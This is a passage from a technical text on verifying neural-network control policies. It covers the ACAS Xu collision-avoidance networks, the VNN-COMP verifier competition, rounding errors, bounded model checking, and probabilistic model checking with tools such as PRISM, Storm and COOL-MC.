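Researchers have tested many of these methods on ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system. Its designers calculated the original table of scores by dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from a known model. Their model allowed for imperfect sensors. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so engineers compressed it by training neural networks to reproduce its scores. Katz and colleagues tested a version with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Results for ACAS Xu show what verifiers can do with a small policy network, but they are not evidence about the safety of policies learned by trial and error.

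Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and scores each of the five advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the inequalities in $Y$ are reversed from those in the gearbox example. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second.

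Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some of them on many networks and others on only one. These are the ones they describe in detail:

| Property | Proved | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never advise "clear of conflict" (two properties, same result for each) | 42 | 0 | 0 |
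| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

They also proved the remaining three, each on one network. The first two properties in the table concern scores rather than the chosen advisory, so $Y$ can describe more than forbidden actions.

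The two properties were violated for different reasons. Thirty-five networks broke the second property because they strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the fault lay in the property. The violation in the last row was a real fault in the network. The verifier found a specific input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce, confirming a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. The plan was to retrain the network.

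Katz and colleagues also checked how far the inputs could shift before the advisory changed. Around one of five test points, Reluplex found a shift of at most 0.05 that changed the advisory, but proved that no shift of up to 0.025 could do so. For another point, proving that the advisory stayed the same for shifts of up to 0.1 took about four hours. A stronger property limits how much the scores can change between any two nearby inputs. Checking it requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

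Each of these properties concerns a single advisory, so proving them does not show that a series of advisories keeps aircraft apart. Researchers have found simulated encounters in which ACAS Xu networks lead to a collision.

### How verifiers perform in competition

VNN-COMP is a competition for neural network verification tools, held annually since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses 150. For each set of problems, or benchmark, the organisers scale the tools' points so that the best tool scores 100. The main ranking in 2025 covered 16 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 1,600.

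| Tool | Place in 2025 | Score in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,566.9 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 1,430.2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,228.4 | 3 |
| CORA | 4 | 987.2 | 6 |
| NNV | 5 | 796.4 | 5 |
| nnenum | 6 | 740.3 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 593.3 | 12 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark shows how much verifiers have improved since Reluplex. It has 186 problems: the first four properties on all 45 networks, and the other six on one network each. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved the first property, and it failed on four networks. Faster hardware accounts for some of the difference.

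The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading tools because it is now too easy. Marzari and colleagues found that many methods perform similarly on it but differ much more on policies trained for other control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. On these policies, methods based on bounds did better than exact solvers as the number of problems grew.

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. Networks in the 2025 competition ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on the largest network, an image classifier, though some of them allowed changes to only one pixel. It solved 62.5% of the problems on two vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters each, after the benchmark's organisers had removed the easy ones. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites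 networks so that they compute the same function but contain more units that could be either active or inactive. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of those problems. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on both what a policy does and how the network represents it.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, among 13 tools. Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, came ninth. The main ranking grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The organisers also introduced a file format that can describe properties of several networks, or of several runs of the same network, and two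 new ACAS Xu benchmarks use it.

### Finding every unsafe input

A counterexample shows that a policy can fail, but not whether it fails at one isolated point or across half its inputs. Some methods therefore try to calculate the whole set of unsafe inputs:

$$\Gamma = \{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}$$

Engineers can use this set to collect more training data where the policy fails, estimate how serious the remaining risk is, or build a safeguard that keeps the system away from those states.

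Branch and bound can also do this. In the example with the constant −0.1, the unsafe inputs run from $x = 0$ to $x = 0.1$. Repeated halving eventually produces the region from 0 to 0.0625, where interval bounds put the lead between −0.1 and −0.0375, so every input in the region is unsafe. The verifier has then found 62.5% of the unsafe set, and the region from 0.0625 to 0.125 is still undecided. One more split raises the share to almost 94%. The undecided part shrinks quickly with one input, but with many inputs the boundary of the unsafe set can be a complicated surface, and covering it may take an enormous number of small boxes.

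Finding the exact set is #P-hard. Solving a problem in #P (pronounced "sharp P") means counting solutions, while solving one in NP only means deciding whether a solution exists. If the inputs of the network built from a logic puzzle can only be 0 or 1, and "unsafe" means that every clause is true, the number of unsafe inputs is the number of solutions to the puzzle. Counting these can be hard even when finding one is easy.

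Approximate methods are faster but miss part of the unsafe set. Marzari and colleagues compare them on an aircraft collision-avoidance task (VCAS) and three control tasks. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters, on VCAS. The table gives the share of the unsafe set that each approximate method found, its error and its running time.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
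|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%, 0% error, 12.8 s | 90.48%, 0.02% error, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06% error, 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole | 75.5%, 0% error, 32.37 s | 76.47%, 0.27% error, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3% error, 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 75.1%, 0% error, 85.42 s | 76.51%, 0.5% error, 12.2 s | 75.63%, 0.3% error, 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7%, 0% error, 656.47 s | 85.02%, 0.3% error, 260.23 s | 90.08%, 0.3% error, 66 s |

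PREMAP relies on linear bounds. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also use random samples, so their guarantees are only probabilistic, but they were faster on every task. For most purposes, an error of half a percent matters less than the 10% to 25% of the unsafe set that these methods miss. A partial set is good enough for choosing new training data, but a safeguard that blocks only the listed states would let the policy fail in the unsafe states that were missed. A safeguard needs an over-approximation of the unsafe set, even if it then blocks some safe states too.

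### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

The proofs described so far treat numbers as exact, but computers round after almost every operation. If the true lower bound on a lead is −0.000001 and rounding turns it into 0.000001, the verifier reports a false rule as proved. Baluta (2026) warns in *Azkaban* that certification algorithms can become unsound in this way when programmers translate them directly into code. Baluta studies systems that prove a property of a network while keeping its weights secret. The problem is worse in these systems because their arithmetic is less precise.

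Reluplex is also vulnerable to rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have made the program at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivot steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. A safer approach is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always contains the true one.

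Rounding can also affect counterexamples. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, so they scored the competition twice. The official ranking accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property when the organisers ran it themselves. The alternative ranking also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth.

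The choice of scoring made a large difference on SoundnessBench, a benchmark in which every property is false by design. CORA reported 18 of these properties as proved, and NeuralSAT reported 12. The official scoring gave both tools full points for these answers, while the alternative deducted 150 points for each one. On a benchmark of image classifiers, NNV fell from first place to last because the alternative counted 19 of its 190 proofs as wrong.

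Allowing a margin for error, however, can make two opposite answers correct. Suppose the smallest lead anywhere in $X$ is 0.00005. The rule is true, and a verifier can prove it. But if the judges accept counterexamples that fall short of a violation by up to 0.0001, an input with this lead also counts as a violation. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues require the input to lie exactly within $X$. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot count against another tool that claims a proof.

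Almost equal scores also matter for a real controller, because its hardware rounds numbers. Two cars running the same network on different chips could choose different actions. Engineers can guard against this by proving that the safe action's score exceeds every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error.

Wrong answers also have causes other than rounding. SobolBox samples many inputs and may report a property as proved if it finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. On 100 problems built from logic puzzles with known answers, it got 10 right and 33 wrong, scoring −4,850 points. Agate finished last in 2026 partly because a late programming error corrupted its counterexamples.

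That error was easy to detect, because anyone can run the network on a supposed counterexample. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. To make this easier, the verifier can write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. For the worked example, the proof would list the two ranges, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, and the lower-bound calculation for each. The checker would confirm that the ranges cover all of $X$ and repeat the arithmetic with exact fractions. Its result would not depend on how the verifier chose the split, so a mistake in that much more complicated code could not make a false rule pass.

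Proofs for real networks are much longer. For the first ACAS Xu property, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, and a proof would have to cover every resulting case. In 2017, Katz and colleagues listed checkable proofs as future work. Kaulen and colleagues still describe them as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require tools to produce them.

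## Why correct single actions can add up to an unsafe sequence

A policy can satisfy every rule about single actions and still cause an accident, because most accidents result from several actions and from changes in the environment between them. Verification tools rarely address this. The ten original ACAS Xu properties, which Ladner and colleagues still used in 2026, each concern one output of one network. Only three of the methods in Marzari and colleagues' table analyze more than one step, and the field has no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods.

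Marzari and colleagues define safety over time using a set of starting states $X_0$ and a set of unsafe states $S_{\text{unsafe}}$:

$$s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every } s_0 \text{ in } X_0 \text{ and every } t \ge 0.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, which depends on the environment as well as the policy.

### Why sequences need a model

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

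1. A frozen policy fixes one action for each state.
2. It does not fix the state that comes next. For the gearbox, that depends on the engine, the road and the driver's foot.
3. If engineers know nothing about the environment, any state may follow any action.
4. Therefore they can exclude a sequence only if it contains an action that the policy never takes in the state concerned.

Van Wesel and Goodloe conclude that without a model all sequences are possible, which is slightly too strong. If a gearbox policy never shifts down, two downshifts in a row cannot happen, whatever the car does. But a useful policy takes each of the three actions in at least one state. For any two actions, there is then a state where the policy picks the first and a state where it picks the second, and without a model, nothing rules out the second state following the first.

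The first two premises hold for any frozen policy. Engineers can change the third, because they nearly always know something about what can follow an action. How much they need to know depends on the property they are verifying.

### Two requirements that memory can simplify

R5 forbids two shifts in a row, and R6 requires at least η "stay" actions between shifts. As in the earlier example of a policy with memory, R5 becomes a single-action rule once the state includes the last action. It then forbids shifting in the 6,710 states where the last action was a shift.

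R6 needs a counter $c$ that counts the "stay" actions since the last shift and stops at η. If η is 3, the counter has four possible values and the table grows from 3,355 rows to 13,420. R6 then forbids shifting in the 10,065 rows where $c$ is 0, 1 or 2. A program can check both rules by reading the table.

These checks need no model of the car, but they rely on the software setting $c$ to 0 after a shift and adding 1 after a "stay". Engineers can confirm this from a few lines of their own code. They can also use the counter as a lockout that blocks every shift while $c$ is below η. R6 then holds whatever the table contains, but the lockout may block a shift that another requirement depends on, so engineers have to check the other requirements with the lockout in place.

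Without memory, R5 needs some knowledge of the car, though not much. Suppose the policy shifts up from second gear in every row at 4,500 rpm or above. In third gear, it shifts up at 4,500 or above and down at 1,500 or below. Engineers know two things:

- Shifting from second to third gear divides the engine speed by 1.5.
- Between two decisions, the engine speed changes by at most 5% for any other reason.

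The 4,500 row includes readings down to 4,250, so the first upshift happens between 4,250 and 6,000 rpm. The shift lowers the engine speed to between 2,833 and 4,000 rpm, and the 5% margin widens that range to between 2,692 and 4,200. After rounding, the controller looks up a row between 2,500 and 4,000, and all of those rows contain "stay". If the sensors are accurate, no second shift can follow immediately. Repeating the calculation for the other seven possible shifts would show whether R5 holds, without any information about hills or the throttle.

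A vaguer model may not be enough. If the engine speed can change by 10%, the upper limit becomes 4,400 rpm, which rounds to 4,500, where the policy shifts up again. This counterexample may be *spurious*, meaning the model permits it but the car cannot do it.

### Bounded model checking

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) applies similarly weak models to neural networks. Its tool, whiRL, checks policies that manage computer systems, including Aurora, which decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. For each of its last ten sending rates, Aurora receives three measurements: how quickly the delay is changing, the delay compared with the lowest so far, and the amount of data sent compared with the amount that arrived.

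Nobody has an exact model of the internet, so whiRL uses little more than the structure of these 30 inputs. When a new set of measurements arrives, the oldest set drops out and the other nine shift by one place. One state can follow another only if their nine shared sets match. The newest measurements can take almost any value, so a proof covers a wide range of connections, including some that could not exist.

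*Bounded model checking* searches for a violation within a fixed number of states, $k$:

1. Make $k$ copies of the policy network, one for each state in the sequence.
2. Require the first state to be a possible starting state.
3. Require each later state to be a permitted successor of the one before.
4. Ask a neural network verifier whether any of the $k$ states can be bad.
5. If the answer is yes, return the sequence as a counterexample. If it is no, increase $k$ and repeat.

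Written as a formula, the question is whether there are states $x_1, \dots, x_k$ such that

$$I(x_1) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i).$$

$I$ is true of starting states, $T$ is true of a pair of states when the second can follow the first, and $B$ is true of bad states. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or".

The copies make verification much harder. If verifying one network with $n$ units takes time proportional to $2^n$ in the worst case, verifying $k$ copies takes time proportional to $2^{kn}$. Finding no violation also covers only $k$ states, and a violation could still occur at the next step.

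Eliyahu and colleagues also check *liveness* properties, which require something good to happen eventually. A finite run can't show that it will never happen, so whiRL searches for a loop. If the system can return to an earlier state without passing through a good state, it can repeat the same steps forever.

### Proving a property for runs of any length

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) extended the tool to prove properties of runs of unlimited length. The new version, whiRL 2.0, uses *k-induction*. It first uses bounded model checking to check whether the first $k$ states of every real run are acceptable. It then checks whether $k$ acceptable states in a row can be immediately followed by a bad one, starting from any state, including those that no real run reaches. If the first $k$ states are always acceptable and no such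 sequence exists, no run ever reaches a bad state, because the first bad state would have to follow $k$ acceptable ones.

In a simplified gearbox example, every drive starts in second gear at 2,000 rpm with the throttle fully open, and the engine gains 500 rpm between decisions unless the controller shifts. The policy shifts up at 4,500 and 5,000 rpm. It picks "stay" at 5,500 and 6,000 rpm, speeds that never occurred in training. It shifts down into second gear only at low engine speeds. The requirement is that the engine never exceeds 6,000 rpm in second gear.

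| $k$ | Sequence ending in a bad state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 → 6,500 | Exists, so increase $k$ |
| 2 | 5,500 → 6,000 → 6,500 | Exists, so increase $k$ |
| 3 | ? → 5,500 → 6,000 → 6,500 | Does not exist |

The only speed that could come before 5,500 rpm is 5,000 rpm, and the policy shifts up there. The first three states of a real drive are 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 rpm, all acceptable, so the requirement holds forever. This policy would violate a single-action rule that required an upshift at 5,500 rpm, although the fault can never matter under these conditions.

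The method can also fail to finish. If the engine can hold a steady speed, it can stay at 5,500 rpm for any number of steps before rising to 6,500. Such a sequence exists for every $k$, although it never occurs in a real drive. Engineers then need an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step and excludes all bad states. In this example, "in second gear, the engine is at 5,000 rpm or below" is enough.

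whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods, increasing $k$ until it finds a counterexample, completes a proof or runs out of time. For liveness, it asks whether $k$ consecutive states can all fail to be good. If they cannot, a good state occurs at least once in every $k$ steps.

### Results for three learned controllers

Both teams studied the same three systems, including Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of each four-second piece of a streamed video, and DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs.

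| System and property | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora: in excellent conditions, eventually change the rate | No violation up to $k$ = 10 | Not reported |
| Aurora: in excellent conditions, eventually raise the rate | Violated at $k$ = 2 | Proved at $k$ = 2, in seconds |
| Aurora: under heavy data loss, lower the rate immediately | Violated at $k$ = 1 | Not reported as proved |
| Aurora: under continuing heavy loss, eventually lower the rate | No violation up to $k$ = 8, then out of time | Proved at $k$ = 5, in about 4.5 hours |
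| Pensieve: when downloads are fast, eventually leave the lowest resolution | Violated at every $k$ from 2 to 8 | Not reported as proved |
| Pensieve: when downloads are slow, eventually avoid high resolutions | No violation up to $k$ = 8 | Proved in a narrower form at $k$ = 1, in about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM: when no resources are free, wait | Violated at $k$ = 1 | Proved that it never waits if the queue is full of identical jobs |

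The two results in the second row conflict. Eliyahu and colleagues found a loop in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate on an excellent connection until it reaches the minimum. That loop contains two consecutive states of the kind that the later proof rules out, so the two results cannot both be true of the same network and model. Amir and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they may have used a separately trained network.

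The longest counterexample for Pensieve is a 36-second video in which every piece after the first arrives at the lowest resolution, although the connection could have supported a higher one. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect the cause is the reward function, which penalises interruptions heavily and so gives the policy little incentive to choose a higher resolution and risk an interruption.

The proof for slow downloads covers less than the informal property. The formal statement, in the extended version of *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), requires only that some lower resolution scores above the highest one, so Pensieve could still pick the second highest. It also applies only when each piece takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

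whiRL found individual states in which the DeepRM scheduler tried to start a job with no resources free. whiRL 2.0 then showed that this fault is general by proving that, with five identical jobs in the queue, the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the machines are. A single-action check could have found this fault because it occurs in one step.

Amir and colleagues also trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until their rewards were similar. Despite their similar rewards, the versions failed in different ways under heavy loss. Some failed only when the highest recent loss measurement was at least twice the lowest, while others failed once the measurements passed a fixed level.

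None of these results applies directly to the original products. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's activation functions with ReLUs and retrained it, because their verifier could not handle the original functions. They also made Pensieve and DeepRM deterministic. Some of the real systems include rules that override the network when it makes an obviously bad choice.

### Searching backwards from a collision

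To find out whether two planes collide, a verifier has to calculate where each advisory takes them, so shifting the measurements along is not a detailed enough model. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this calculation for the 45 drone collision-avoidance networks described earlier.

The verification used assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The drone also keeps a constant speed, and it follows each advisory immediately and exactly. The sensors are perfect. If the system fails under these assumptions, sensor error or a slow response cannot be the cause. A collision here means a *near mid-air collision*, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

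Bak and Tran round the state before each network receives it, so they don't have to reason about the inside of the networks. In their first attempt, they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and the drone's heading to 1.5 degrees. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the network on each one it needs. The method works for networks of any size or type.

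The search starts from collisions and goes backwards in time:

1. Take a small group of collision states and assume a last advisory, such as "weak right".
2. Calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. The assumed advisory fixes the turn rate, so this calculation is exact.
3. Split the result into rounded states and run the networks on them, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before.
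4. Keep only the states where the network really gives the assumed advisory, and repeat from there.

If no states remain, that group of collisions cannot happen in the rounded system. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, it has found a complete path to a collision, because the system becomes active only within that distance.

Bak and Tran place the intruder at a fixed point and direction, since only relative positions matter. The number of starting groups, or partitions, is then

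$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200.$$

The factors are 4 position cells, 11 ranges of drone speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories, and 2 vertical cases, in which the aircraft either stay at the same height or approach each other vertically.

A collision in the rounded system might be caused by the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay each one with the original, unrounded networks. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, Bak and Tran make the rounding finer and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a real collision in the original system or with a proof that the rounded system is safe, which does not show that the original is safe.

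### The collisions it found

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the first collisions it found also occurred in the original system. In one, a drone flying at 140 feet per second meets an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to avoid the collision.

In a second, more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the drone, flying at 114 feet per second, is already moving away from the intruder's path. When the aircraft are about 54,500 feet apart, the system advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns, mostly weak ones, for almost a minute. These turn the drone nearly 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft pass within 254 feet of each other. A single weak turn is harmless when the intruder is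 nine nautical miles away, but without the series of turns there would have been no collision.

Another collision takes 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before it happens, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

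They also looked for conditions in which the system is safe. They proved that a version with positions rounded to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second is safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a real collision in the original, unrounded system, with the drone flying at 964 feet per second.

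Engineers could make such a proof apply to the deployed controller by building the rounding into it, though this would probably reduce performance slightly. The proof would still rule out collisions only at one-second intervals, and two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that using slightly larger sets of states could extend the method to the time in between.

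### Simulations of the same encounters

For comparison, Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same favourable assumptions, with 100 batches for each kind of encounter. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or one in about 88,000 runs. When they also approached each other vertically, the average was 0.07, or one in about 21 million. Most batches of the second kind therefore contained no collisions and would have made the system look safe.

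The simulations also found a narrower range of failures than the backward search did. In the simulated level-flight collisions, the drone averaged 133 feet per second and never exceeded 452, while the intruder averaged 998. The backward search found a level-flight collision with the drone at 882 feet per second. (The paper's text describes the simulated collisions as involving slow intruders and fast drones, but the speeds it reports are the reverse.)

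These averages are not accident rates, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range, which includes combinations that may be very rare in real airspace. The system's designers ran 1.5 million simulations with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000 encounters. Such studies usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce the total and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the tail chase.

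Bak and Tran studied networks that compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so their result does not show that the fielded system has the same faults. The networks copy the original lookup tables imperfectly, and Bak and Tran did not test the tables themselves. They also did not assess the networks against the minimum operational performance standards for ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues cite.

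## Checking sequences against a probabilistic model

Bounded model checking and backward search establish whether a bad sequence can happen. In a real gearbox it often can, because any shift can occasionally engage too late, so engineers also need to know how likely the sequence is. Van Wesel and Goodloe accept a failure probability of up to $10^{-5}$ in R3, the engine speed limit. Checking such a bound requires an environment model with probabilities, usually an MDP.

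### From a decision process to a Markov chain

An MDP lists what can follow each action but leaves the choice of action open. A frozen policy settles that choice. The result is a *Markov chain*, in which each state has just one set of probabilities for the next state. If $Tr(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, the chain that the policy induces has the probabilities

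$$P(s,s') = Tr(s, \pi(s), s').$$

Consider a gearbox model with only three states: normal revolutions, high revolutions and over the limit of 6,000 rpm. At high revolutions, two actions matter:

| Action at high revolutions | Back to normal | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shift up | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Stay | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the policy always shifts up here, the "stay" row has no effect on the chain. At normal revolutions the policy stays in gear, and the engine reaches high revolutions with probability 0.01 per step.

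For a policy that chooses at random, Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, weight each action's outcomes by the probability that the policy takes it:

$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Tr(s,a,s').$$

A policy that shifts up 99% of the time and stays 1% of the time would exceed the limit from high revolutions with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00299, about three times the probability of 0.001 for a policy that always shifts up.

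### Stating the requirement in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes what must be true along a single run. It has four main operators:

- **X φ** (next): φ holds in the next state.
- **F φ** (eventually): φ holds now or in some later state.
- **G φ** (always): φ holds now and in every later state.
- **φ U ψ** (until): ψ holds at some point, and φ holds in every state before it.

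The strict form of R3 is G ¬over, where "¬" means "not". R5, which forbids two shifts in a row, is G(shift → X ¬shift).

A run either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) adds a bound on the probability of the runs that satisfy a condition. For example,

$$P_{\le 0.00001}\bigl(F^{\le 1000}\ \text{over}\bigr)$$

requires that the engine exceeds its limit within 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.00001. PCTL is more restricted than LTL in one respect, since each temporal operator must have its own probability bound. It can bound the probability of eventually reaching fourth gear and the probability of eventually reaching fifth, but not the probability that both happen in the same run.

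### Checking R3

PRISM and Storm are *probabilistic model checkers*, programs that take a model and a formula and compute the probability. In PRISM's language, the three-state chain looks like this:

```
dtmc
module engine
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 normal, 1 high, 2 over the limit
  [] s=0 -> 0.99:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> 0.999:(s'=0) + 0.001:(s'=2);
  [] s=2 -> 1.0:(s'=2);
endmodule
label "over" = s=2;
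```

Each line with an arrow gives a condition on the current state, followed by the possible next states and their probabilities. The last one keeps the engine in the failed state, so the model records whether the engine has ever exceeded the limit.

Without a time limit, the calculation requires one linear equation per state. Let $x_N$ and $x_H$ be the probabilities of ever exceeding the limit from normal and high revolutions:

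$$x_N = 0.99\,x_N + 0.01\,x_H, \qquad x_H = 0.999\,x_N + 0.001.$$

The first equation gives $x_N = x_H$, and the second then gives $x_H = 1$. A car that drives forever will eventually exceed the limit. More reliable shifts would only delay this, unless their failure probability were zero.

Similar equations give the expected time to failure, which is 101,000 steps from normal revolutions. That is a rate of about 0.0000099 per step, so the controller appears to meet the memorandum's bound. But van Wesel and Goodloe don't say over what period the bound applies. For a limit of $k$ steps, the tool works upwards from $k = 0$, where both probabilities are zero:

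$$p_N(k) = 0.99\,p_N(k-1) + 0.01\,p_H(k-1), \qquad p_H(k) = 0.999\,p_N(k-1) + 0.001.$$

| Steps, starting at normal revolutions | Probability of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 0.98% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% |
| 100,000 | 62.8% |

The same controller meets the bound over two steps but misses it by a factor of nearly 1,000 over 1,000 steps, which is a 17-minute drive if each step lasts one second. To meet the bound over that many steps, the probability of a failed upshift would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

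Engineers can also set the bound per trip. Suppose the driver switches off the engine with probability 0.001 per step at normal revolutions. The first equation becomes $x_N = 0.989\,x_N + 0.01\,x_H$, and the solution is $x_N = 1/101$, or about 0.99%. This figure needs no step limit because every trip ends.

### Building only the states the policy reaches

Realistic models grow quickly because each new variable multiplies the number of states. Adding slope, with five values, and throttle position, with ten, increases the gearbox table from 3,355 states to 167,750. This growth is called the *state explosion* problem.

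A frozen policy helps because it never visits many of these states. COOL-MC, a tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, built on top of Storm, constructs the chain as follows:

1. Start in the initial state and ask the policy for its action.
2. Add every state that can follow this action, with its probability.
3. Repeat for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. Pass the finished chain to Storm.

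COOL-MC runs the policy network without analysing its weights, so the network can have any size or architecture. However, COOL-MC requires a finite number of states and actions, and a policy without memory.

| Task | States in MDP | States in chain | Transitions in MDP | Transitions in chain | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 5 s | about 0 s |
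| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s | Failed |

The taxi policy keeps to a few routes, so its chain has only 3% of the full model's states. In collision avoidance, almost every state remains, probably because the two obstacles move around the whole grid whatever the policy does. The chain there has fewer transitions, though, and this reduction mattered on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, where Storm could not handle the full 10 × 10 model. The agent and the two obstacles have two coordinates each, and the chain for an $n \times n$ grid has $n^6$ states. Widening the grid from 10 to 12 cells therefore roughly triples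 the number of states, which made the check fail.

COOL-MC can also model a sensor that cannot distinguish between certain states. If a taxi's gauge shows the same reading for fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows, at each of these levels, any action that the policy would take at one of them. A state can then have more than one allowed action, so Storm calculates the lowest and highest possible probabilities instead of a single one.

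### Policies that choose at random

The original COOL-MC treated a random policy as if it always took its most likely action. Gross and Spieker include every action with a probability above zero, which makes the chain larger.

| Task and question | Most likely action only | Every possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide with an object | 0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
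| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |

In the climbing game, the simplification changed the probability of failure from 1 to 0. The question had no time limit, so the cause may be the same as in R3, where a small risk recurs until failure is certain. Engineers can deploy a policy either with its random choices or with the most likely action fixed, but the result applies only to the version they checked.

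Storm took only 2 seconds on the full Avoidance model without the policy, because it didn't have to run the network. That calculation gives a collision probability of 1, which is the worst that any policy could do and doesn't show how likely the trained policy is to collide.

### Comparing a policy with the best possible one

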